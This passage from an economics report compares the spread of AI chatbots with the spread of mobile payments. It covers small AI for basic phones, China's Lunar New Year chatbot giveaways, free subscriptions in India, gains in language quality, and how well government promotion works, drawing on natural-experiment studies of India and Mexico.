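One response is to design AI for the phones and networks people already have. The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for two approaches. In one, the model is small enough to run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. In the other, people call or text a large model that runs in a data centre.

A model's size depends on its parameters, the internal numbers that store what it has learned. A model with up to ten billion parameters needs between 2 and 20 gigabytes of memory and can run on a laptop or a good phone. One with more than 100 billion usually needs a data centre. Matching the first version of ChatGPT took 540 billion parameters in 2022, but only 3.8 billion by 2024. Those 3.8 billion parameters take up 7.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 1.9 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. The compressed model fits on many smartphones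 but not on a basic handset.

A voice service doesn't require the handset to do anything new. Typically, a caller asks a question aloud, a remote computer turns the speech into text, an AI model writes an answer, and another program reads it out. One such service, Ask Viamo Anything, works over an ordinary phone call, so its users don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

An AI model that runs offline needs a more capable phone than an AI service reached by call or text, which works on the cheapest phones but needs a signal. Someone with neither a good phone nor a signal can't use either, and both kinds of phone need charging. Offline models mostly suit narrow tasks, because a program that only recognises diseased leaves can be far smaller than a chatbot.

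Evidence supports some of these services. Nuru, which diagnoses crop diseases from photographs without an internet connection, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did. Cough Against TB, which analyses the sound of a cough, correctly flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, though its usefulness also depends on how many healthy people it flags by mistake. PROMPTS answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Swahili by text message. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought care more often. More than three million people have enrolled in the service. The tutoring service Rori, also tested in a trial, is cheap because it combines scripted lessons with a large model in a data centre.

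The shortage of experts encourages these users to adopt AI, much as the shortage of bank cards encouraged people to adopt M-PESA. They already have a phone, and their alternative is a long journey or no advice at all. A mother in rural Kenya can get help from AI without a computer or smartphone. But these services answer a limited range of questions, so they can help a country skip a stage but not overtake countries where people use AI for most of their office work.

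Companies also have less reason to provide small AI than Safaricom had to provide M-PESA, which earned fees on many transactions. The World Bank argues that a tool for poor farmers may never cover its costs, however cheap it is to run, because the people it helps can't pay what it is worth to them. Governments or donors may have to fund it. Small models also handle complicated questions less well than large ones and fail more often in situations unlike their training data. These weaknesses matter most in medicine.

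### Why better AI favours people with good tools

Card holders had little reason to pay by phone, which in Han and Wang's model saved them only half a cent on every $100. Experiments with AI have found much larger gains for people who already had good tools, such as computers and search engines. In experiments the World Bank lists, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in 56% less time, and office workers with an early version of ChatGPT spent 40% less time on simple writing tasks.

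An invented example shows how better AI can reverse the order of two countries. In the poorer country, the average income is $1,000 and nobody has good advisers, so bad decisions cost people 10% of their income. In the richer one, the average income is $30,000, everyone has advisers, and bad decisions cost 4%. With AI, bad decisions cost 3.9% in either country. Each person in both countries gains the equivalent of $20 for every year they put off the cost of starting to use AI.

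AI saves a person without advisers 6.1% of their income. By Han and Wang's formula, they use it once their income passes $20 / 0.061, or about $328. Someone with advisers saves only 0.1% and needs an income of $20,000. If AI improves until bad decisions cost 2% of income, the threshold falls to $250 for people without advisers and $1,000 for people with them. The table shows the share of people above the threshold in each country, assuming the same income distribution as in the payments model.

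| Version of AI | Users in the poorer country | Users in the richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than advisers | 72% | 51% |
| Same quality, half the starting cost everywhere | 85% | 72% |
| Same quality, half the starting cost in the poorer country only | 85% | 51% |
| Much better than advisers | 78% | 97% |

Cheaper AI increases use in both countries and leaves the poorer one ahead, while better AI puts the richer one ahead because it gives people there a good reason to use AI when they had little before. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of output as good as the first ChatGPT's fell from about $20 to a few cents, and the best models became far more capable.

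The example treats AI as a rival to advisers and leaves out advisers who use it themselves. Including them would favour the richer country further. But some improvements mainly help people who have little to begin with. A chatbot that understands speech removes the need to read or type, which helps someone who can't do either much more than it helps an office worker. That is closer to the third row of the table, and to M-PESA in Kenya, where agents made it cheap to join.

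## Messaging apps, phone companies, free plans and local languages

M-PESA was easy to join because it reached people through shops they already used. Alipay and WeChat Pay reached people through apps they already had, and WeChat became the standard example of a super-app, which combines messaging, payment and many other services. China's technology companies are now promoting AI through the same apps, while phone companies in India have given away AI subscriptions. But the methods that spread payments may not work as well for AI, because a chatbot, unlike a payment service, is useful even to someone who knows nobody else with one.

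### Why payments need a crowd

Tencent could offer WeChat Pay to people who already used WeChat to message each other. Once they had received a cash gift or linked a bank account, they could spend money through the app, which gave shops a reason to put up a QR code.

An invented example shows why those existing users mattered so much. Suppose a payment app would save a shopper $10 if every shop accepted it, and signing up is a hassle she would pay $4 to avoid. She joins once 40% of shops accept it, because 0.4 × $10 = $4. Shops accept it once 30% of their customers have it. If the app starts with no users, neither shoppers nor shops join, although they would all gain if everyone did. If it launches inside a messaging service where half of shoppers already hold a balance, the shops accept it at once and the other shoppers follow.

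A cash giveaway can also get a payment app past this point. The company can then stop paying, because shoppers and shops give each other a reason to stay.

A chatbot's value to one person depends little on how many others use it. AI therefore doesn't need a super-app to get started, but a giveaway also achieves less than it does for payments. Someone who tries a chatbot for a coupon and finds it of little use won't find it more useful because her neighbours have joined. She can also switch to a rival, or use both, without persuading anyone else to move. AI has some network effects, since people learn uses from each other, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations is harder to leave, but neither holds users as firmly as a payment method that every local shop accepts.

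### China's holiday giveaways

China's AI companies tested this in February 2026, when they gave away money and goods over the Lunar New Year holiday. In Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), the analyst George Chen said "history is repeating," referring to the contest between Alibaba's and Tencent's payment apps a decade earlier. Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan (about $437 million), Tencent 1 billion and the search company Baidu 500 million. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that these three and ByteDance spent over 8 billion yuan in all.

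The companies offered or promoted their chatbots through apps that people already had. The Asia Society reported that Alibaba used its shopping sites and Alipay to give out rewards for using its Qwen chatbot. Tencent built its chatbot, Yuanbao, into WeChat and connected it to WeChat Pay. ByteDance put its chatbot, Doubao, into Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where people can message it as they would a friend.

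Two research firms counted the daily users and got very different numbers. Pan and Goh reported AICPB's figures for Reuters, and Wallstreetcn gives QuestMobile's.

| Chatbot and research firm | Daily users before | Peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, AICPB | about 25 million | over 100 million | lower |
| Doubao, QuestMobile | 84 million | 144.5 million | above its earlier level |
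| Qwen, AICPB | under 10 million | 30 million | 22 million on 21 February |
| Qwen, QuestMobile | 17 million | 73.5 million | well above its earlier level |
| Yuanbao, AICPB | 20 million | 50 million | sharpest fall of the three |
| Yuanbao, QuestMobile | 7 million | 40.5 million | almost back to its earlier level |

AICPB and QuestMobile may disagree about Yuanbao's starting point partly because AICPB's figure is for early February, when Tencent's giveaway had already begun, and QuestMobile's is for January. But their estimates of Qwen's peak differ by a factor of more than two, and Alibaba hadn't published its own figure, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Both firms agree that all three apps gained users quickly and then lost many of them.

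Yuanbao had the closest ties to a super-app and kept the fewest of its new users. Qwen seemed to keep more, but Alibaba had extended its coupons until 3 March, so many people still had a reason to open it. Chinascope reported that only 12% to 13% of users remained after 30 days, though it cited unnamed industry data. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver interviewed in the Michigan Public report, ordered a free milk tea through Qwen and then went back to Doubao.

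The people who stayed during the campaigns also used the apps less. Average daily use of Qwen fell from 6.3 minutes per person to a low of 3, and use of Yuanbao fell by about a third. Doubao's average fell less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7.

The giveaways reached people who are usually slow to adopt new technology. Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) names older people and residents of smaller cities as targets. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article, 49% of the people in Yuanbao's giveaway lived in third-tier cities or smaller places. Since Yuanbao then lost nearly all its gains, most of these people probably didn't become regular users.

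### Agents that shop

A chatbot can answer questions without a second party, but AI agents that shop and book through a person's accounts depend on other businesses, so they have some of the network effects of payments. An agent is more useful when more shops, airlines and clinics accept its orders, and they have more reason to accept them when more customers use it.

A super-app has an advantage here. Someone who asks Qwen for a milk tea sees drinks from nearby shops, chooses one and pays with a single tap, without leaving the chat. If she uses Alipay, Qwen already has her delivery address. Alibaba didn't have to persuade each shop to accept Qwen because it already ran the marketplaces and the payment system. A company that makes only a chatbot has to negotiate access or make its agent work on websites designed for people, and the sites' owners may block it.

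People placed about 200 million orders through Qwen during the holiday. Over 100 million of those were for drinks, and Alibaba was handing out 25-yuan coupons with no minimum spend. Morgan Stanley estimated that the subsidy cost 5 billion yuan, assuming every order used a coupon. The orders show that an agent connected to a super-app can handle shopping on a huge scale, but not how many people would shop this way at full price.

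Agents can do many other tasks, such as office work, without any merchants having to join. WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI product for office work, had more than 10 million daily users by November 2026, eight months after its launch.

### Assistants inside messaging apps

People who already use a messaging app can use an assistant inside it without finding and installing another app. On 18 November 2026, Tencent reported that Xiaowei, the personal assistant inside WeChat, had 30 million daily users, the first figure it had given. WeChat has 1.45 billion monthly accounts, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026), so about one account in 50 was using Xiaowei on a given day. But Tencent was still testing Xiaowei with a limited, growing group, so most other users may not have had access. It is too early to say whether WeChat can spread Xiaowei as it spread WeChat Pay.

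South Korea's main messaging app, KakaoTalk, added ChatGPT in October 2025. Microsoft's estimate of the country's AI User Share rose by 6.4 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the largest rise of any leading country. Microsoft's method doesn't directly count conversations inside a messaging app, so KakaoTalk could have raised the estimate only if people who tried ChatGPT there also began using it on a computer.

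The data on WhatsApp has the same gap. Meta announced in May 2025 that a billion people a month were using Meta AI, its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. That is more than Microsoft's estimate for all the AI tools it counted in that half-year, which was 15.1% of the world's working-age population, or roughly 800 million people. Microsoft's list includes the Meta AI website but not the assistant in WhatsApp, and Meta's total may include many people who tapped the assistant's button only once in a month. If so, messaging apps have brought AI to a very large number of people, but far fewer use it regularly.

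### Free subscriptions

India has had the largest experiment with free subscriptions. In July 2025 the phone company Airtel began offering its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search tool. Its rival Jio followed in October with 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan for eligible customers, and in November OpenAI offered Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. The 360 million figure is the number of people who could claim Airtel's offer, rather than the number who did.

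India's AI User Share rose from 14.2% in the first half of 2025 to 15.7% in the second, a proportional increase of about 10%, compared with 8% for the world. It should have risen more if the offers had brought in a great many new users. India was also missing from Microsoft's list of the fifteen fastest-growing economies up to the first quarter of 2026, so its share must still have been below 18%. But the estimate assumes that AI use on phones follows general phone traffic, so it could easily miss a surge among phone customers.

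Another reason to expect a modest effect is that Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT already had free versions. The offers made better models and higher limits free to people who could already use AI at no charge, so they may have increased use among existing users more than they increased the number of users.

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has no paid version, so people in poor countries don't need a credit card to use it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, helped by partnerships with companies such as the phone maker Huawei. But total AI use barely rose in the second half of 2025 in the African countries that have their own estimates. It went from 7.8% to 8.1% in Kenya and from 11.7% to 12.3% in Zambia. DeepSeek may have drawn more users from other chatbots than from people new to AI chatbots.

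Free AI is also expensive to provide, because every chatbot answer uses computing power, while sending one more payment costs almost nothing. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan, about $2 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent may recover some of that from paying customers. It put WorkBuddy's sales at an annual rate of over $500 million in November, but based that figure on a single week around the end of a free offer. Payments also gave Alibaba and Tencent a way to sell loans, and it isn't yet clear whether consumer AI will bring in as much.

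### Countries with and without a super-app

A country does not need a super-app to reach high AI use, and having one does not guarantee it. The United Arab Emirates, the world leader in AI use, has no app that plays the role of WeChat. Neither do Ireland, France or Norway, where about half of working-age people use AI, according to RYT9. People in these four countries mostly open a chatbot's own app or website. South Korea, which has KakaoTalk, is behind all four. Japan and Thailand, which both rely on LINE, a messaging app with many added services, are further behind still.

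Microsoft's estimate of China's share, only 16.3% in the second half of 2025, is too weak to support the case against super-apps, even though it looks like the strongest evidence for it. The estimate implies about 160 million users, but Microsoft's original list of tools left out both Yuanbao and Doubao, and Doubao alone had about 163 million monthly users early in 2026. China's share would be about 17% if everyone in Microsoft's count also used Doubao, and about 33%, the same as the American figure, if nobody did. Microsoft also gives DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market, which makes sense only if the calculation leaves out Doubao.

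Misra and colleagues estimated that China's AI User Share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, the sharpest rise that Microsoft recorded in the country. DeepSeek had no super-app, messaging service or payment system, and people came because the chatbot was good and free. Microsoft's lower figure for the second half of the year suggests that some of them may not have stayed.

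### Better Korean, Japanese and Thai

Microsoft instead attributes the fastest growth in Asia to AI models becoming much better at Asian languages. The table combines its estimates with those IT之家 and RYT9 reported for the second quarter of 2026.

| AI User Share | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 57% |
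| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% | 48% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.7% | 12.4% | 13.4% | 47% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 25% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 25% |

GPT models have become much better at Korean and Japanese. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 50% of the questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. With GPT-4o, the gap fell to 9 points. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other.

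This could well matter to someone who writes emails in Korean all day. A chatbot that writes well saves her much more time than one that misreads a polite form or writes stiff sentences. The improvement is larger for her than for an American, whose chatbot already wrote well. Growth in South Korea and Japan has been about twice as fast as in the United States.

The growth that Microsoft attributes to better Korean in early 2025 may owe more to a craze for AI-generated pictures. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point for Korean and says OpenAI released it to all users in April 2025, but people without a subscription had been able to use it, within limits, since May 2024. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator. Koreans used it to turn their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and the craze brought in millions of first-time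 users.

The picture craze can't explain all of South Korea's gains either, because the biggest came in early 2026, long after it had faded. Microsoft suggests that many of the people the craze attracted kept using ChatGPT for other things, in which case it would have worked better than the Chinese giveaways. The South Korean government was also promoting AI in schools and public services in late 2025. All these changes came within about a year, so national totals can't separate their effects.

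Comparing countries gives a somewhat better test. The benchmark that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, but one of these is the main language in only three of Microsoft's fifteen fastest-growing economies: South Korea, Japan and El Salvador. India and Indonesia, whose main languages are covered, weren't among the fifteen. Models probably improved in Thai, Mongolian and Vietnamese too, but the benchmark doesn't include those languages, and Microsoft offers no score showing improvement in Thai. Better language skills are probably one cause of the growth in South Korea and Japan, but for Thailand that is still a guess.

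### Languages that models handle poorly

Many of the countries that might leapfrog speak languages with little text online for a model to learn from, which researchers call low-resource languages. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this holds back AI use in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where such a language dominates, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of these countries are also poor, so the researchers gave extra weight to the comparison countries that most resembled them in income, electricity, internet access and age. The gap shrank to 2.1 percentage points. By this estimate, about 12% of working-age people in the low-resource countries would use AI if there were no language barrier, instead of 10%.

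That is a shortfall of about 21%, with an uncertainty range of 4% to 38%. Two of the researchers' four statistical methods gave ranges that just included zero. After weighting, the comparison rested on the equivalent of only 21 countries. The researchers found no clear sign that the gap grew or shrank between 2024 and 2025.

The way the study classifies countries is a more serious weakness. It puts Benin in the high-resource group, presumably because its official language is French, and neighbouring Burkina Faso in the low-resource group. Microsoft assigns both countries the West African average, so the study can't detect any difference between them. Treating countries like Benin as French-speaking also ignores everyone there who doesn't read French. Both problems would tend to hide an effect of language, so the true effect may be larger.

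*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) offers more direct evidence from 686,722 conversations that regular users of Microsoft's free chatbot had between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was larger than the share of the population who could speak it. Either many people were using a second language, or the chatbot mainly attracted those who knew English well.

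Daepp and Slaughter then compared how often people used each language with how well 15 AI models did on an exam translated into it. Nearly every language that scored below about 65 had less than a hundredth as many users as English. Above that score, use rose with the score. The average score was 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for the five African languages tested.

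If there really is a threshold near 65, a model could improve a lot in Yoruba without attracting many Yoruba speakers, then attract them quickly once it passed that score. But languages with high scores also tend to have more speakers who are rich and online. The comparison doesn't adjust for this, so the pattern could come partly from income. It also describes people who were using AI in 2024.

Models have improved since then, and the average score for the 14 languages that Microsoft tracks, which include Swahili and Yoruba, has moved closer to the English score. But that average can rise while the weakest languages stay far behind, and it excludes thousands of others. The exams are also written, so a good score in a farmer's language does not show that a model can understand her speech, accent and local names for crops when she phones a voice service.

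## What government promotion has done

Governments promote AI with strategies, courses, school lessons and targets. The effects of promotion are easier to study in payments, because some payment policies affected certain places earlier or more strongly than others, and economists could compare those places. An AI strategy usually covers a whole country at once, so there is no similar group without it to use as a comparison.

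### Public payment systems in India and Brazil

India launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds, in 2016. A bank-owned organisation runs it under the central bank's oversight. Customers choose among competing apps, such as PhonePe and Google Pay, and can pay a shop that uses a different one. Shops need only a printed QR code, and since 2020 they have paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments. By August 2025 UPI was handling 20 billion payments a month. Mobile payments as a whole grew from less than 10% of India's electronic payments to about 80%, according to *Age Shapes the Adoption of New Technologies*.

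Brazil's central bank went further with Pix, which it launched in November 2020 and runs itself. It ordered every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join and made transfers free for individuals. In the central bank's 2024 survey, 76% of Brazilians used Pix and 69% used cash.

Anyone who joined Pix on its first day could pay anyone with an account at a large bank, whereas a new payment app usually starts with few users.

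The growth of UPI and Pix can't all be due to the state, though. Jio began giving away mobile data in India within months of UPI's launch, and Pix arrived during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people were avoiding cash.

### India's sudden cash shortage

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People could deposit old notes at a bank but could withdraw only limited amounts in new ones, so cash in circulation fell by almost half in November. People could still spend the money in their accounts electronically. The shortage was largely over by February 2017.

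In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) used this shortage to test whether a temporary push can have a lasting effect. They studied shops that accepted payments through India's largest digital wallet, which cost nothing to join and required only a phone and a bank account. The number of payments rose by more than 150% in the first week and roughly doubled each week for the first month. When cash returned, growth slowed, but shops did not abandon the wallet. People who had debit cards also used them more, but the number of cards did not clearly rise.

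Other things might have changed across India at the same time, so the economists compared districts. New banknotes reached the public through particular branches, known as chest banks, and cash was scarcer in districts where these branches held a smaller share of deposits. More shops joined the wallet in those districts, and new shops kept joining at a faster rate there after the shortage ended, which the shortage alone can't explain. The likely reason is that each shop that joined made the wallet more useful to customers, and therefore to other shops.

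Districts close to cities where the wallet was already popular responded most. Crouzet and colleagues estimated that adoption would have been 45% lower if shops had not benefited from other shops' use of the wallet.

Modi aimed to expose hidden wealth and remove forged notes. The cash shortage also made people spend less for a time, and the economists don't claim that it did more good than harm. Their shop data end in June 2017, but central bank figures for all mobile wallets show rapid growth until at least the end of 2019.

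### Debit cards for poor families in Mexico

Mexico's government encouraged electronic payment without restricting cash. Between 2009 and 2012 it gave debit cards to one million poor households that received benefits from the Prospera programme. The benefits were already paid into savings accounts, but households without a card had to visit a branch to withdraw them. Higgins (2024), in *Financial Technology Adoption*, measured how the cards affected shops and other customers.

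The cards reached different towns at different times, in an order unrelated to the towns' earlier trends, so Higgins could compare towns that had received them with towns still waiting. According to the 2022 version of *Financial Technology Adoption*, the share of households with a card in the median town jumped from 36% to 54%. Two years later, the number of corner shops with card terminals was 18% higher than in towns still waiting. About 26% of corner shops had a terminal before the programme, so an 18% increase would bring the share to about 31%. The share of supermarkets with terminals didn't change, because nearly all had them already.

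Once more shops took cards, other people had more reason to get one, and their card ownership rose by 21%. The richest fifth of consumers moved 13% of their supermarket spending to corner shops. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that corner shops' sales rose by 6% and their profits by 19%. Supermarkets lost about as much in sales as the corner shops gained.

Higgins also surveyed corner shop owners in similar towns outside the programme. Only 11% to 16% expected a terminal to raise their profits by more than the average gain in towns where the cards arrived. Some owners seemed to underestimate how many new customers a terminal would bring. But a shop does gain less from a terminal when few customers have cards, so each owner had a sensible reason to wait. Higgins suggests in *FinTech Adoption and Its Spillovers* that governments can overcome this reluctance by paying benefits into accounts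 with cards or into mobile money.

### Why a short push can last

In the model that Crouzet and colleagues use, a shop that relies on cash earns *M*, and a shop that uses the wallet earns

*M*ᵉ + *C* × *X*,

where *X* is the share of shops using the wallet and *C* measures how much each shop gains from the others. Suppose cash is normally worth 10 a day to a shop and the wallet is worth 8 + 5*X*. The wallet is then the better choice only once more than 40% of shops use it. Suppose also that shops are slow to act, so that each month 20% of those that would gain from switching do so.

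A severe shortage cuts the value of cash to 5 for two months, and a milder one cuts it to 7.5 for four months. In both cases the wallet is worth more than cash even if no other shop uses it, so shops start to switch. The table shows how many shops use the wallet when cash returns.

| Shops using the wallet at the start | After the severe two-month shortage | After the milder four-month shortage |
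|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, then falls | 59%, then keeps growing |
| 10% | 42%, then keeps growing | 63%, then keeps growing |

The short shortage has a permanent effect only in the district that started with some users, so it widens the gap between the two districts. The longer shortage gets both districts past 40%. The full model, in which shops also look ahead, gives a similar result. A shortage about half as severe and twice as long would have raised long-run adoption in India by about 20% and left smaller differences between districts.

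For a chatbot, *C* is close to zero, so people who joined only for a subsidy should leave when it ends if nothing else has changed, as many did after China's holiday giveaways. A government can still have a lasting effect by teaching people to use AI, since they need to learn only once. People may also learn from each other, which would spread the benefit, though Crouzet and colleagues found that this mattered less than network effects for the Indian wallet.

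### Nigeria's eNaira

Nigeria's central bank launched the eNaira, a digital form of the national currency, in October 2021. A year later it had about 860,000 personal wallets, fewer than one for every hundred bank accounts. According to an International Monetary Fund paper, 98.5% of wallets went unused in an average week.

At first only people with bank accounts could open a wallet, and their banks' apps could already send money instantly. The wallet offered them little improvement, much as paying by phone offered little to the card holders in Han and Wang's model. Shops had little reason to accept a currency that almost nobody spent.

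Nigeria had its own cash shortage in early 2023, when the central bank withdrew old banknotes faster than it supplied new ones. The number of eNaira wallets jumped to about 13 million, but a year later the eNaira still made up less than 1% of the country's currency. Nigerians who needed an alternative to cash mostly turned to bank transfers and private apps such as OPay, which other people already used.

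### What governments do to promote AI

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and adopted a national AI strategy covering nine sectors the same year. It also let companies test new products under relaxed rules and offered special visas to skilled workers. Microsoft argues that these policies made AI familiar to residents before chatbots arrived, and cites surveys showing high trust in AI there. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells AI to governments and invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024.

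The UAE's government also uses AI in its own public services. This could raise the country's AI User Share, but only indirectly, by making people more comfortable with the technology. Someone who renews a licence through a government assistant doesn't count as a user unless they also open one of the chatbots on Microsoft's list.

Training could have a more direct effect. Singapore gives citizens credits for courses, including some in AI, and Saudi Arabia began a campaign in 2024 to teach AI skills to a million people. Governments tend to report how many people enrolled or finished, which doesn't show how many were using AI before the training or six months after it.

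Few governments have paid for people's AI subscriptions. In February 2026, Singapore announced six months of free access to premium AI tools for citizens who take certain AI courses. The courses may give people a reason to keep using the tools after the free period. But India's much larger giveaways had no obvious effect on the number of users.

School programmes will take longest to affect these figures. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both introduced AI lessons for all school years in the autumn of 2025, and Beijing began requiring at least eight hours a year. Most of these pupils are under 15, so AI User Share doesn't count them yet.

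South Korea's experience suggests that a school programme can also be withdrawn before it has much chance to work. It introduced digital textbooks with AI tutoring in March 2025. After complaints from teachers and parents, parliament stripped the books of official textbook status that August, so schools no longer had to treat them as part of the core curriculum.

A strategy changes people's use of AI only through measures such as these. The World Bank warns of "AI-washing", in which governments set up agencies to "do AI" that change little in practice. It presents Singapore as well organised, with one ministry setting the direction and existing regulators for finance, competition and personal data applying common principles in their own fields. That may help Singapore manage AI well, but the Bank does not estimate how many more people use AI because of it.

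### China's targets

China has the most ambitious official targets for AI use. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the AI Plus plan, which calls for AI in science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target is for the "penetration rate" of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

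The plan doesn't say how to measure this rate. If owning a phone with AI features counts, China could reach 70% mainly because people replace old phones. If people have to use an agent regularly, the target is much harder to reach. Officials who must meet a target have an incentive to choose the easier definition.

Much of China's growth came before the plan. The government's internet research centre, CNNIC, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million, or 36.5% of the population, in June 2025, two months before the State Council published its targets. DeepSeek became popular during those six months. Microsoft's estimate for later in the year is less than half CNNIC's June figure, but it probably misses users of Doubao.

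Earlier policy may still have helped, although people didn't need a national plan to try DeepSeek. The government had first announced an AI Plus initiative in March 2024, and Chinese cities were already subsidising computing power for AI companies.

### Whether policy explains the leaders

If promotion made the UAE, Singapore and South Korea successful, they should have gained users faster than similar countries that promoted AI less. The table uses estimates from Microsoft. Countries that already have many users have fewer people left to win over, so the last column divides each country's gain by the share of people who weren't using AI at the start.

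| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Gain, in percentage points | Gain as a share of initial non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 70.1% | 10.7 | 26% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 | 15% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 4.8 | 12% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 6.9 | 12% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 48.4% | 6.7 | 11% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 48.6% | 3.3 | 6% |
| Canada | 33.5% | 37.3% | 3.8 | 6% |

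The UAE stands out, and South Korea does to a lesser extent. Singapore, which promotes AI at least as systematically as South Korea, did no better than France or Ireland. The UAE and Singapore started 2025 almost level, but by the second quarter of 2026 the UAE was nine points ahead (Jassem, 2026, *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*). Both governments promoted AI, so the gap can't be explained simply by whether a country did so.

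France, Ireland and Norway all published national AI strategies between 2018 and 2021, so they don't show what happens without promotion either. Canada adopted a strategy in March 2017, seven months before the UAE, but the share of people who use AI there is only about half the UAE's. Canada's strategy concentrated on research, so the comparison suggests that adopting a strategy early does little by itself to increase use.

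About two-thirds of the rise in South Korea's AI use between October 2024 and the end of 2025 came before the policy measures that Microsoft partly credits for it. Those measures date from July to November 2025, and Microsoft also credits AI models' better Korean and the popularity of AI-generated images. It reports that use had grown by more than 80% since October 2024, which implies a starting share of about 17%. Use had already reached 25.9% in the first half of 2025.

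One of those measures was the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 but took effect only in January 2026. The other main measures were a national committee and plans for more specialist schools. These measures seem unlikely to have led many Koreans to start using chatbots within months. They might have contributed to the growth in 2026, but better models might have done so too.

Saudi Arabia's share rose from 23.7% in the first half of 2025 to 31.4% in the second quarter of 2026, faster than the world average. Its climb of five places in the latest quarter exaggerates the change, because countries in that part of the ranking are very close together. In the previous quarter, only 0.3 points separated the United States in 21st place from Poland in 24th.

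### Small, rich countries with many foreign workers

Income explains some of the lead that Singapore and the UAE have over most of the world, but not their lead over other rich countries. Norway and Ireland are richer per person than the UAE, and both are more than 20 points behind it.

Comparing Singapore with Paris or Dublin would be fairer than comparing it with France or Ireland, because Singapore is a single city. Most people in the UAE also live in or near a few large cities, while France's average includes farming villages. Suppose 30% of a country's people live in big cities, where 60% use AI, and the rest live elsewhere, where 35% do. The national figure would be 42.5%, far below Singapore's, even though the country's city residents use AI about as much as Singaporeans do.

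Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population. Many are professionals who work in English, the language chatbots handle best, and Ata notes in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* that the World Bank cites the country's inflow of skilled AI workers. Many others are builders, drivers and domestic workers, who have less use for a chatbot at work. The makeup of the workforce therefore can't fully explain a share of AI users above 70% unless many manual workers use AI too. The share can also rise when AI users move in, even if no existing resident changes their habits.

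Foreign workers tend to be young adults, and age affects how quickly technology spreads. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that Indian businesses were quicker to accept mobile payments where their customers were younger. If the same is true of AI, businesses serving young customers would have more reason to offer AI services, and the UAE would have an advantage over Norway even with identical policies.

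Both countries had invested for years in online public services and digital identity systems before chatbots appeared. These government policies probably helped, but they did not promote AI itself. Another country could copy the UAE's AI ministry more cheaply than its internet access and digital services, but the ministry alone would not replace them.

The UAE may also not lead the world by as much as Microsoft estimates. The World Bank puts the country in the top ten for ChatGPT use, which supports a high ranking but not a lead of any particular size, and the UAE's use of Claude is relatively low.

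### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare people who were offered a programme with similar people who weren't, before and after it began. A government could offer AI training in some randomly chosen districts this year and in the rest next year. If AI use rose this year from 20% to 30% in the first group and from 20% to 26% in the second, the training would account for about four points of the first group's ten-point rise, so measuring that group alone would overstate the effect.

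Random selection is best but not essential. Higgins used the order in which Mexican towns received their cards, and Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti used the location of bank branches. In the study of age and mobile payments, Crouzet and colleagues used past birth rates to separate the effect of age from other differences between districts. For AI, researchers would also need figures for regions within countries and a measure of regular use, which AI User Share doesn't provide.

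No published study appears to have tested a national AI promotion programme this way. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where the privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. The ban evidently disrupted the work of people who already relied on AI, though only briefly, but it provides little evidence about whether a government can persuade others to start using it.

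### Strategies in low-income countries

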